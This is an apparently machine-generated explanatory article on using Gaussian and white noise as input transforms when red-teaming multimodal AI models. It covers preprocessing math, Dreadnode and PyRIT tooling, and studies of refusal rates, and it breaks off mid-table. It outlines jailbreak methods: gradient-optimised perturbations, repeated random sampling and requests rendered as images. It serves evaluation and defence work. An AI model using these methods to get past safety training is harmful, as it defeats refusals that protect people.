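# Gaussian and white noise as input transforms in red teaming multimodal models

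## Noise as a test input for models that see and hear

Gaussian noise and white noise are random signals that a tester adds to an image or a recording before sending it to an AI model. A program makes Gaussian noise by drawing a value from a normal distribution independently for each pixel or sound sample. It makes an image look grainy, like a photograph shot in poor light. White noise has equal average power at every frequency and sounds like the hiss of an untuned radio. The terms overlap because the samples of white noise are often Gaussian. Red teams, who attack a system to find its failures before others do, add this noise to test whether a model that refuses a harmful request still refuses when the input is degraded.

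Before multimodal chat models existed, engineers had for years added noise to inputs to test whether image classifiers and speech recognisers still worked in bad conditions. Red-teaming software adopted the method more or less unchanged. But a recogniser fails a noise test when it gets the object or word wrong, whereas a chat model fails a red team's test when it understands a harmful request and answers it. Noise could easily cause the first kind of failure while preventing the second, because it can stop the model from understanding the request.

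### How the models work and what red teams count

A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. Typically an encoder turns the image or recording into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector brings those vectors into a form that the language model can read next to the words of the prompt, and the language model writes the answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the chain as

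$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

where $X_i$ is the input in one modality, $E_i$ its encoder, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ the step that combines the modalities and $g$ the part that produces the output $Y$. Noise changes $X_i$ and nothing else, so any effect on a refusal has to pass through the encoder. Developers often pretrain encoders on large collections of a single kind of data, and Jain and colleagues point out that perturbations made to fool ordinary image or audio classifiers can fool these encoders as well.

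Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests after its main training, by training it on unsafe requests until it declines them. Unsafe examples are much harder to collect in images or sound than in text. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), multimodal models therefore typically inherit their safety from the language model inside them, with little safety training of their own.

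Red teamers summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) scores the output as harmful. The rate depends heavily on the judge. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 trained annotators rate 2,904 responses on a five-point scale of harm, without knowing which model had written them. The attack success rates were about 62% for Mistral's Pixtral 12B and about 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, both models from 2024. A common, cheaper method is to ask a language model to score each response 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. The two methods can disagree about the same response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger,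 rest on rates that can't be meaningfully compared. The number of tries matters as much as the judge, especially with random noise.

### Random noise, repeated sampling and optimised perturbations

Researchers call many kinds of small changes to an input "perturbations", so a reader can mistakenly think an experiment showed that grain on a photograph breaks safety training when it tested something quite different.

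In the simplest case, the tester draws one random pattern, adds it to the input and reads one answer. The pattern doesn't depend on the model, so anyone who can send the model an image can do this.

Repeated sampling uses the same kind of noise but draws a new pattern for every try, and counts the request as a success if any try works. The tester still needs no access to the model's internals, only permission to send many queries and an automatic judge. If each try had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be $1-(1-0.01)^k$, or about 63% for $k = 100$. Real tries are not independent in this way, but the example shows why a success rate from repeated sampling and one from a single attempt are different quantities. A comparison also needs a control that repeats the clean input just as often, because when a model samples its answers at random,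 some tries may succeed without any noise.

An optimised perturbation may look like noise to a person, but it isn't random. The attacker computes it. Jain and colleagues write the jailbreaking version as a search for the change $\delta$ that makes harmful content $C_{\text{harmful}}$ most likely to appear in the output of the model $F$:

$$\arg\max_{\delta}\; P\big(C_{\text{harmful}} \in F(X+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

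The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The attacker usually uses gradients to calculate how each pixel affects the output, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, trims the total change back to the limit, and repeats. This requires the model's weights. Without them, an attacker can compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the target model, or estimate a helpful direction from many queries to the target.

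| | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, single attempt | Adds one random pattern and reads one answer | Sending one input |
| Repeated sampling | Tries many random patterns and counts any success | Many queries and a judge |
| Optimised perturbation | Computes a pattern for a chosen output | Usually the weights; otherwise a substitute model or many queries |

Most of the research involves images or video. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Thirty-six assume no access to the model's internals and 16 assume full access, though these counts cover every type of attack, including ones that write instructions into an image.

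Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had already put the difference between random and optimised changes into two formulas, for a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The left side is the average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions that occur in the world. The right side is the accuracy under the worst change of size less than $b$ that an adversary could find. Adding noise once draws one sample from the distribution averaged on the left, while optimisation searches for the minimum on the right. Repeated sampling falls between the two because it keeps the worst of $k$ random draws. How close it gets to the minimum has to be determined by experiment.

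### From corruption tests to attack catalogues

Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, which imitates what a camera produces in low light, as well as blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts. They divided each classifier's errors under a corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, to put hard and easy corruptions on a similar scale. The newer ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) but 80% as many under Gaussian noise, so most of its improvement on clean images did not carry over to noisy ones.

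Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a companion set, ImageNet-P, with a measure similar to the repeated sampling that red teams now do. They made more than 30 frames from a clean image, adding different faint Gaussian noise to each, and counted how often the classifier's answer differed from its answer to the clean image. This measures how often noise alone changes the answer, whether or not the original answer was right.

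Speech researchers began using noise earlier and for more practical reasons. Street noise, wind and background chatter are always present in real recordings, and Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that speech researchers focused more on these than on adversarial sound. Collections of noisy test audio date back to at least 2000. Engineers also use noise in training. NVIDIA's tutorial *How to Synthesize a Noisy Dataset* shows how to mix noise into speech to train a recogniser to handle it. This is a form of data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones.

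Libraries then gathered these alterations in one place. *AugLy* (2022), by Papakipos and Bitton of Meta AI, describes a library of over 100 augmentations for audio, images, text and video. Many copy what people do to media online, such as adding captions or taking screenshots. Gaussian noise is now a standard function. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* adds it to images or video frames with a default sigma of 0.1. According to its *v1.0.0* release notes, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) has 27 image "perturbers" for testing computer vision, including noise. None of these authors was trying to make a model misbehave.

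### Noise in Dreadnode's catalogue and in PyRIT

Dreadnode, a US company that makes red-teaming software, built a catalogue of attacks from these alterations. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe the company's system as a combination of attack strategies, which decide what to try next, transforms, which alter the input, and scorers, which judge the answer. In May 2026 they counted over 450 transforms, most of them for text; image noise was among the three multimodal modules. They report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model using prompt search and rewritten prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how well noise works. Dreadnode added end-to-end support for image, audio and video attacks on July 9, 2026, according to its *End-to-end multimodal AI red teaming* (2026).

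Dreadnode's *Multimodal Transforms Reference* now covers more than 160 transforms for images, audio and video. `add_gaussian_noise` takes two parameters, a scale that sets the strength of the noise and a seed that fixes the random draw so another tester can reproduce the same pattern. `add_white_noise` takes a seed and a target signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels. The reference also includes related types of noise (Laplace, salt-and-pepper and shot noise for images; pink noise, brown noise and the babble of several talkers for audio) and many transforms that hide a written instruction in an image or spread one across video frames.

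Every transform carries a modality label, which the software uses to match it to the right input. Given a list containing both noise transforms, it applies Gaussian noise to the image and white noise to the recording, and leaves the written prompt unchanged. If there is no image, the image transform does not run. Dreadnode's user guide, *Multimodal Red Teaming*, includes a worked example with this pair. If the model replies in more than one modality, the trial takes the highest score among them. The guide's newest version sorts findings into jailbreaks, refusals and errors, and Dreadnode counts an empty reply to a clearly harmful clip in a speech-to-speech test as a refusal. This rule is reasonable for clean speech but riskier for noisy speech, because an empty reply might equally mean that the model couldn't make out any of the speech.

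The catalogue's reference list cites ImageNet-C for shot noise, speckle noise and several blurs; AugLy for whole families of augmentations; and published jailbreak papers for techniques such as drawing a request as text inside an image. It names no attack paper for plain Gaussian or plain white noise, and it gives no success rates. The noise's presence in the catalogue is evidence that it is easy to apply, but not that it works.

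PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, offers noise for audio but not for images. Microsoft's *pyrit prompt converter*, the reference for PyRIT's converters, includes one that adds white noise to audio. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_converter.audio_white_noise_converter* shows that this converter draws its samples from a normal distribution, so the noise is both white and Gaussian. It sets the noise level as a fraction of the largest value the file format can hold, not relative to the speech, so a quiet speaker ends up with a worse signal-to-noise ratio than a loud one at the same setting. The converter has no seed parameter. For images, Microsoft's *Image Converters* demonstrates text overlays, compression, colour saturation, resizing, rotation and layering one image on another, but not Gaussian noise. PyRIT's `NoiseConverter` uses a language model to add typing and grammar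 errors to text. Van Doren and Ford filed 66 of their 726 prompts under "adding noise or distractions", and their sample prompt of that type is also text, a sentence cluttered with stray characters.

### Is safety training uneven across modalities?

Dreadnode's reason for all these transforms, which it states as fact, is that "safety training is unevenly distributed across modalities", so a model may refuse a written request but comply when the same request arrives as an image or speech. The claim about training is probably right, because most safety training happens in text. The evidence is mixed on whether models then behave less safely with images and sound.

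In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič translated adversarial prompts into seven languages and found that rendering them as images raised attack success and lowered refusals, especially in less widely used languages such as Slovenian. Van Doren and Ford also expected multimodal prompts to be more effective, but found the reverse. Their 26 red teamers paired each multimodal prompt with a text-only version that used the same strategy, and across four models the text-only prompts were slightly more effective. Only Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to the multimodal versions.

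Newer models show little difference when the whole request simply moves from one channel to another. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests across modalities, six models received 200 harmful goals in single-turn tests and refused them at these rates:

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
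| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

The image and audio rates lie within four points of the text rate, except for GPT-4o on images. The large gap there is misleading, because none of GPT-4o's valid answers counted as full compliance and the refusal figure leaves out non-responsive outputs. For audio, the direction of the difference from text can also depend on the model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts and Alibaba's Qwen2 to written ones, though both differences were small.

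The unevenness is much clearer when the harm is in the image and the text is innocuous. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs both harmful and harmless text with different images in ten vision-language models, and finds that refusal depends mainly on the text. Five of the ten refused directly harmful text more than 90% of the time, whether it came with a harmful image, a blank one or none. When a harmless question came with a harmful image, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Some of those answers may be appropriate, since describing a disturbing photograph is not always harmful. But *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the wording, keeping the unsafe image and the underlying intent fixed, and finds that explicitly harmful wording pushes the internal states of both Qwen3-VL-8B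 and Gemma-3-12B strongly towards refusal.

Drawing a request as an image moves it to a channel where training may be less thorough, whereas noise leaves the request in its original channel and makes that channel harder to read. To work as an attack, noise would have to disrupt whatever triggers the refusal while leaving the request intelligible, and uneven training doesn't guarantee that noise can do both. If refusal depends mainly on the text, Gaussian noise on a picture that accompanies a written request should have little effect, because the written request is unchanged. White noise on a spoken request is a more serious test because the noise alters the request itself.

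## How noise is added to images and audio, and what reaches the model

The noise a tester adds to an image or recording is usually stronger than the noise that reaches the language model. Software may first compress and shrink the image, or resample the recording and convert it into a spectrogram. Several of these steps weaken random noise much more than they weaken the picture or speech. How much they weaken the noise depends on details such as the image's size and the recording's sampling rate, so the same noise setting can test one model much more severely than another.

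### Gaussian noise on pixels

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full strength, a program adds Gaussian noise to each number $x$ like this:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma n,\; 0,\; 1), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

To add Gaussian noise to an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a program draws a number $n$ for each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by sigma and adds the product to the value. A clip function then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1, because ordinary image files can't hold values outside that range. At sigma 0.1, about two thirds of the values change by less than 0.1 and 95% change by less than 0.2.

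Most image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a sigma of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale equals 25.5 on the file's scale. A sigma of 25 in a paper is almost certainly on the 0-to-255 scale. A small value such as 0.5 could be on either scale, and it would nearly hide a photograph on the 0-to-1 scale but be invisible on the 0-to-255 scale. Before encoding, most vision-language models subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.27 for CLIP, a widely used image encoder. For CLIP, noise added after that division with a sigma of 0.1 has a sigma of only 0.027 on the 0-to-1 scale. Some software takes the variance, which is sigma squared, so a setting of 0.01 may mean a sigma of 0.1.

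Image engineers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead of sigma. It compares the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in a pixel value, with the largest value a pixel can take:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} \approx -20\log_{10}\sigma$$

The approximation, which ignores clipping, gives a PSNR of 20 dB at sigma 0.1 and about 6 dB more each time sigma is halved. PSNR doesn't depend on what is in the picture, so a dark photograph and a bright one with the same noise have the same PSNR, although the noise hides more of the dark one.

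Two programs can also produce different grain from the same sigma. If a program draws separate values for red, green and blue, the image fills with coloured specks, and the three draws partly cancel in brightness. With the usual brightness weights (about 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue), a sigma of 0.1 in each colour produces brightness noise with a sigma of only about 0.067. If a program draws one value per pixel and adds it to all three colours, the grain is grey and the brightness noise keeps the full sigma of 0.1.

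### Clipping, rounding and compression

Clipping hardly affects a mid-grey photograph, because at sigma 0.1 a pixel at 0.5 would need a draw of five standard deviations to reach either limit. It strongly affects screenshots and black text on a white page, where most pixels are already at a limit. Half of the draws for a black pixel are negative, and clipping turns those back into black. The positive draws remain, so the average black pixel rises to about 0.04. The average white pixel likewise falls to about 0.96, and the page loses about 8% of its contrast. The page's mean squared error is half that of the grey photograph, so its PSNR is 23 dB instead of 20. When red teams draw a request as text inside an image, the image therefore receives weaker noise than a mid-grey photograph would at the same sigma.

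Saving the file may erase very weak noise. At sigma 0.001, the typical change is a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so rounding to whole numbers restores about 95% of the values exactly.

Compression removes stronger noise, but mainly from fine detail. JPEG, the common format for photographs, describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most roughly for the finest ones, because people rarely notice the loss. Independent Gaussian noise adds about the same amount to all 64. At a quality setting of 50, the standard table rounds the finest brightness patterns to multiples of about 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas grey noise at sigma 0.1 contributes about 25 to each. Where the picture has no fine detail, rounding therefore sets about 95% of these components to zero. The coarse patterns have much smaller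 rounding steps and keep most of their noise, so a noisy image looks blotchier and less grainy after JPEG compression. Dreadnode lists JPEG and WebP compression as transforms that a tester can choose, but an app may also compress uploads automatically.

### Resizing and patch embedding

Image encoders usually work at a fixed or limited resolution, so software shrinks large pictures first. The simplest method replaces each block of pixels with its average. When the noise values are independent, the average of $N$ of them has a standard deviation of

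$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

because the variances add up while the sum is divided by $N$. Shrinking a picture from 1,344 to 336 pixels a side averages blocks of 4 by 4, so $N$ is 16 and sigma falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The picture itself changes much less, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values and the average of 16 similar values is close to any one of them. The PSNR, measured against a clean copy that went through the same shrinking, rises from 20 to 32 dB.

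The exact figure depends on the resizing method. For the same reduction in size, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel in 16 and leaves sigma at 0.1. Bilinear resizing alone averages the four pixels nearest to each new position, which lowers sigma to 0.05. Adding antialiasing, which smooths the image before shrinking it, widens this to a weighted average over about 8 by 8 pixels and lowers sigma to about 0.016. A default setting in an image library can therefore change the strength of a noise test by a factor of six.

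A typical encoder then cuts the image into square patches. With 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, there are 576 patches, each holding 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours). The encoder lists the 588 numbers as a vector $p$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that it learned in training:

$$z = Wp + b$$

Noise in the pixels adds $\sigma W n$ to the result. For a single row $w$ of the matrix, this noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the row's length as a vector. A row that averages one colour over the patch has 196 weights of 1/196 and a length of 1/14, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes its output by about 0.007. A row that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights of 1 and −1 and a length of 1.41, so the same noise changes its output by about 0.14. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often differ by less than that. The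 noise therefore leaves the overall colour and brightness of a patch almost unchanged, but features that depend on fine texture can be mostly noise.

| Sigma, 0 to 1 | Sigma, 0 to 255 | PSNR | Sigma after averaging 4×4 pixels | Noise on the mean of a 14×14 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 40 dB | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 26 dB | 0.0125 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 20 dB | 0.025 | 0.007 |
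| 0.2 | 51 | 14 dB | 0.05 | 0.014 |

These figures ignore clipping, and the last column assumes that the noise goes in at the encoder's own resolution, with no resizing afterwards.

A stroke of a small letter in an image might be two pixels wide and ten long. Averaged over those 20 pixels, noise with sigma 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.022. That is negligible next to the contrast between black and white, but it is about half the contrast of pale lettering that differs from its background by 0.05. Noise at this level should therefore leave an ordinary typed request legible but could hide a faint one.

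Adding noise before resizing is a different test from adding it afterwards. If a tester adds noise with sigma 0.1 to the 1,344-pixel picture, block averaging down to 336 pixels reduces sigma to 0.025, and the noise in the mean of a patch is only 0.0018. If the tester adds the same noise to the 336-pixel version, the noise in the patch mean is 0.007. The tester would report a sigma of 0.1 in both cases, but the noise power at the encoder differs by a factor of 16. Matching that power by adding noise to the large picture would take a sigma of 0.4, and the tests would still differ because clipping would cut off about a fifth of the values in a mid-grey area.

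By contrast, noise averages out less within each patch when a small picture is enlarged. If software enlarges a 168-pixel picture to 336 pixels, each patch covers only 7 by 7 of the original pixels, and the noise on its mean is about 0.014, twice as much as at full resolution.

Testers can look up these preprocessing steps in an open model's code, but with a commercial model they may know only the size of the file they sent. Some systems cut a large picture into tiles and encode each one at close to its original resolution, which keeps more of the noise than shrinking the whole picture. Many also let the user choose a level of detail. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024), a study of repeated attacks with random transforms, used the low-fidelity image option for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Its images carried no Gaussian noise, but in a noise test a choice like this would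 change how much of the noise reached the encoder.

### Mixing noise into speech

A digital recording is a sequence of samples, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Its power is the average of the squared samples, and its root-mean-square (RMS) level is the square root of the power. With $P_s$ and $P_n$ for the power of the speech and the noise, and $r_s$ and $r_n$ for their RMS levels, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is

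$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_n} = 20\log_{10}\frac{r_s}{r_n}$$

To reach a chosen SNR, a program measures the level of the speech, scales the noise to

$$r_n = r_s\cdot 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

and adds the two sample by sample. For speech at an RMS level of 0.1 and an SNR of 10 dB, the noise level is 0.1 divided by the square root of 10, or about 0.032.

| SNR | Speech power divided by noise power | Noise RMS for speech at 0.1 |
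|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 20 dB | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 0.032 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 0.1 |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| −30 dB | 0.001 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the noise has an RMS level of 3.2, more than three times the largest value a sample can take, so the tester would have to make the speech much quieter or let most of the noise clip. If an author reports white noise at −30 dB and the speech is still easy to follow, the author probably means that the noise is 30 dB below the speech, which is an SNR of +30 dB.

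The result also depends on which part of the recording the program measures. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech itself, so noise set 10 dB below the whole file's average power is 13 dB below the speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, set the noise from the signal power of each recording, so that loud and quiet speakers received the same SNR. PyRIT's fixed noise level does not ensure this.

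### White noise, Gaussian noise and other kinds

"White" describes how noise spreads its power over frequencies, and "Gaussian" describes how often each value occurs, so noise can be one without the other. If a program flips a coin for every sample and writes 0.1 for heads and −0.1 for tails, the noise is white because the flips are independent, but it isn't Gaussian because it has only two values. If a program draws independent Gaussian values and then replaces each with the average of its neighbours, the noise is still Gaussian but no longer white, because averaging removes high frequencies. Antialiased resizing has the same effect on the noise in an image.

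The spectrum of the noise often affects a model more than its distribution does. A patch average or a Fourier transform adds up many noise values, and the sum of many independent values is close to normally distributed, whatever the distribution of each value. After that step, coin-flip noise and Gaussian noise of the same power look almost alike. Changing the spectrum makes a much larger difference. If the noise in an image consisted of smooth blotches larger than a patch, with the same sigma of 0.1, the patch averages would have a sigma of nearly 0.1, instead of 0.007 for white noise.

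Testers also use other kinds of noise. The power of pink noise falls in inverse proportion to frequency, so each octave (a doubling of frequency) carries the same power. The power of brown noise falls with the square of frequency, and it sounds like a deep rumble. Babble noise is a mix of several people talking at once, so it occupies the same frequencies as a spoken request. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons at a camera sensor, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the brightness. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

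### From the waveform to the spectrogram

Many audio language models use the encoder from Whisper or a similar one. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu et al., 2025), a benchmark of attacks on audio language models, divides the open models it tested into two groups. Seven pass continuous features from a speech encoder to the language model, and three convert the sound into a sequence of discrete audio tokens. Weak noise shifts each continuous feature vector slightly, but it may leave a discrete token unchanged or replace it with a different one. The calculations below apply to encoders with Whisper's front end, the fixed processing that comes before the neural network.

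Whisper first resamples all audio to 16,000 samples a second, which can hold frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. Like shrinking an image, this can remove some of the added noise. White noise in a recording at 48,000 samples a second spreads its power evenly up to 24,000 Hz, so resampling removes two thirds of it. Speech has most of its power below 8,000 Hz and loses little, so the SNR rises by almost 5 dB before the audio reaches the encoder. If the tester resamples the recording first and then adds the noise, all of the noise stays.

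The front end then turns the waveform into a log-Mel spectrogram, a table of how much power the sound has in each frequency range at each moment. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, a paper on recognising children's speech, write the calculation for channel $n$ and frame $m$ as

$$F_n(m) = \log\Big(\sum_k H_n(k)\,\big|\mathrm{DFT}\{x_m\}(k)\big|^2\Big)$$

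The program takes a window $x_m$ of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and uses a discrete Fourier transform (DFT) to find its power at frequencies 40 Hz apart. The weights $H_n(k)$ group these frequencies into 80 overlapping channels, and the logarithm compresses the range of the channel values. The window then moves forward 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 frames a second, or 3,000 for Whisper's fixed 30-second input.

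The channels follow the Mel scale, which imitates human hearing by dividing low frequencies more finely than high ones. The documentation of librosa, a Python library for analysing sound, describes two versions of the scale. The library's default is linear below 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above, and the other follows a single formula. Ahadzi and colleagues give the second version for Whisper, but the Whisper code in Hugging Face's *feature_extraction_whisper.py* (2022) uses the first. Based on the band edges in that code, the lowest of the 80 channels is about 75 Hz wide and the highest about 590 Hz.

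White noise has equal power at every frequency, so a channel that is eight times as wide collects about eight times as much noise, or 9 dB more. Whisper's front end corrects for this. Hugging Face's code divides each channel's weights by the channel's width, an option that librosa also offers, so white noise has roughly the same level in all 80 channels. The division can't restore speech that noise has covered, because it scales the speech and the noise in a channel by the same factor.

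Noise masks quiet consonants first because they are weak and much of their power is at high frequencies. If speech has an average power of $P$, white noise at an SNR of 10 dB has a power of $P/10$, spread evenly here from 0 to 8,000 Hz. A vowel with power $P$, nearly all of it below 1,000 Hz, overlaps with only an eighth of the noise and is about 19 dB above it. An "f" with power $P/100$, spread between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, overlaps with half of the noise and is about 7 dB below it. So a recording with an SNR of 10 dB can contain clear vowels and inaudible consonants. A listener can often guess the missing sounds from context, and a model may do the same, correctly or not. Pink and brown noise have more of their power at low frequencies and would mask this "f" less at the same SNR.

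The logarithm makes noise most conspicuous where the recording was silent. Whisper's front end expresses power as a base-10 logarithm and raises every cell of the table that lies more than 80 dB below the loudest cell to exactly that limit. It then adds 4 and divides by 4, so the 80 dB span a range of 2 units. Take a hiss that lies 40 dB below the loudest cell:

- A silent cell rises from the limit to the level of the hiss, which is 40 dB, or 1 unit.
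- A cell in which the speech is 10 dB stronger than the hiss rises on average by 0.4 dB, or 0.01 units.
- The loudest cell hardly changes.

So the noise moves the silent cell by half of the full range but barely changes strong speech. It fills the gaps between words and the very short silences that come before consonants such as "p" and "t" and help distinguish them.

Because the limit follows the loudest cell, a single loud burst can affect the rest of the recording. A click 20 dB louder than the loudest speech raises the limit by 20 dB everywhere, and the front end then flattens the faintest sounds it would otherwise have kept. Steady white noise doesn't do this unless it is louder than the speech. The front end also adds silence to the end of short recordings. Hugging Face's code pads a five-second spoken request with 25 seconds of zeros, so any noise the tester added to the original recording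 stops abruptly where the padding begins. If the tester adds noise after the recording has been padded to 30 seconds, the noise fills the whole input.

The encoder then passes the spectrogram through two small convolution layers, which combine neighbouring frames. The second layer moves two frames at a time, so the encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds.

Not every front end responds to a steady hiss in this way. Ahadzi and colleagues replaced the fixed logarithmic scaling in a small Whisper model with a normalisation that divides each channel by a running average of its recent level. A constant hiss raises that average, so the division partly cancels it, whereas speech changes too quickly to be cancelled. Together with new filters, this change lowered the word error rate (roughly the share of words the model gets wrong) from 13.16% to 11.08% on recordings of children. They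 did not test added white noise, so the gain can't be attributed to noise removal. Still, two models with the same language model but different front ends could well respond differently to the same noisy request.

### Filters that act before the model

Voice products often process sound before it reaches the encoder. Voice activity detection identifies which parts of a recording contain speech and drops the rest. It can remove noise before, between and after spoken phrases, but not noise that overlaps the words. It can also misclassify an entire recording of a quiet request as noise and discard it, so the model receives nothing to refuse or answer.

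Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to detect segments without speech and output a special marker for them. They found the probability of this marker too unreliable to use alone, so they combined it with a measure of the model's confidence in its transcript. In their tests on long recordings, adding the combined check reduced the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

The makers of commercial voice models rarely publish what happens at this stage, but testers can find hints. When Hughes and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare clips, it detected a change when background noise or music was added but misidentified it. They suspected that voice activity detection was the cause. Google's Gemini recognised background sounds more consistently, at every SNR they tried. If a filter removes most of the added noise, a noisy test is close to a repeat of the clean baseline, and an unchanged refusal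 rate is weak evidence of how the model handles noise.

Denoising software tries to remove noise from underneath the speech as well. A classic method, the Wiener filter, multiplies each cell of a spectrogram by

$$G = \frac{\xi}{1+\xi}$$

where $\xi$ is the estimated power of the speech in that cell divided by the power of the noise. A cell with speech 10 dB above the noise keeps 91% of its amplitude. The "f" from the earlier example, 7 dB below the noise, keeps only about 17%, so the filter removes the consonant along with the hiss. White noise is the easiest kind to filter out, because it is steady and the software can measure it in the pauses. Babble is much harder, because it changes constantly and resembles the speech that the filter should keep.

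Codecs, the programs that compress sound for storage or transmission, also change the noise. Hughes and colleagues imitated a bad telephone line by reducing the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second, applying a telephone codec and converting the result back to 16,000. The first step removes everything above 4,000 Hz, which halves the power of white noise in a recording made at 16,000 samples per second and deletes the "f" entirely. Converting back can't restore what was removed. At low bit rates, some music and internet codecs store only the approximate loudness of a hiss and generate a new one on playback. The model then receives noise of about the right strength but not the pattern that the tester created, even if the tester fixed the random seed.

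### Reading reported settings

The formulas above let a reader convert one paper's settings into another's if the papers state the scale and the point at which the noise was added. Sometimes the direction of the scale is unclear. In one appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a range for background sounds from −10 dB, which they describe as inaudible, to 30 dB, which they describe as dominant. In another, they test from −25 to 25 dB and describe the reverse, with the background almost drowning out the request at −25 dB and the clip sounding like the original at 25 dB.

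The second description matches the standard definition. The first is probably a wording error, since a caption elsewhere in the paper also treats a higher SNR as closer to the unaltered recording. A reader who relied on the first description would be off by a factor of 100 at 10 dB, the middle of that range, because speech has ten times the power of the background under the standard definition and a tenth of it under the reversed one.

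Hughes and colleagues also write that the request and the background are equally loud at an SNR of 1. That is true of a plain power ratio, but in decibels equal power is an SNR of 0 dB. The noise in their repeated attacks was a single recording from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and everyday sounds, rather than white noise. They mixed in background speech before the noise, so if the software measured the level of the file it received, the SNR compares the combined request and background speech with the noise.

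## What noise does to ordinary answers

At the levels red teams usually choose, random noise has little effect on how well current models answer harmless questions. Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.1 lowers the accuracy of recent vision-language models by zero to about four points in most tests, and audio language models keep answering well until white noise is about as loud as the speech. Stronger noise destroys the information needed to answer a question, but many models answer anyway, sometimes with details that were never in the picture or recording.

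### MM-Vet, skill by skill

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. Each model answered the questions once with clean images and once with Gaussian noise added at a sigma of 0.1. The temperature was 0, so the models always chose the most likely next word, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). With noise, InternVL2-8B's score fell from 59.9% to 54.4%, LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 33.0% to 31.3% and MiniGPT-4-13B's from 26.7% to 24.0%.

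The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* divides these scores by skill (clean → noisy, in %):

| Skill | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
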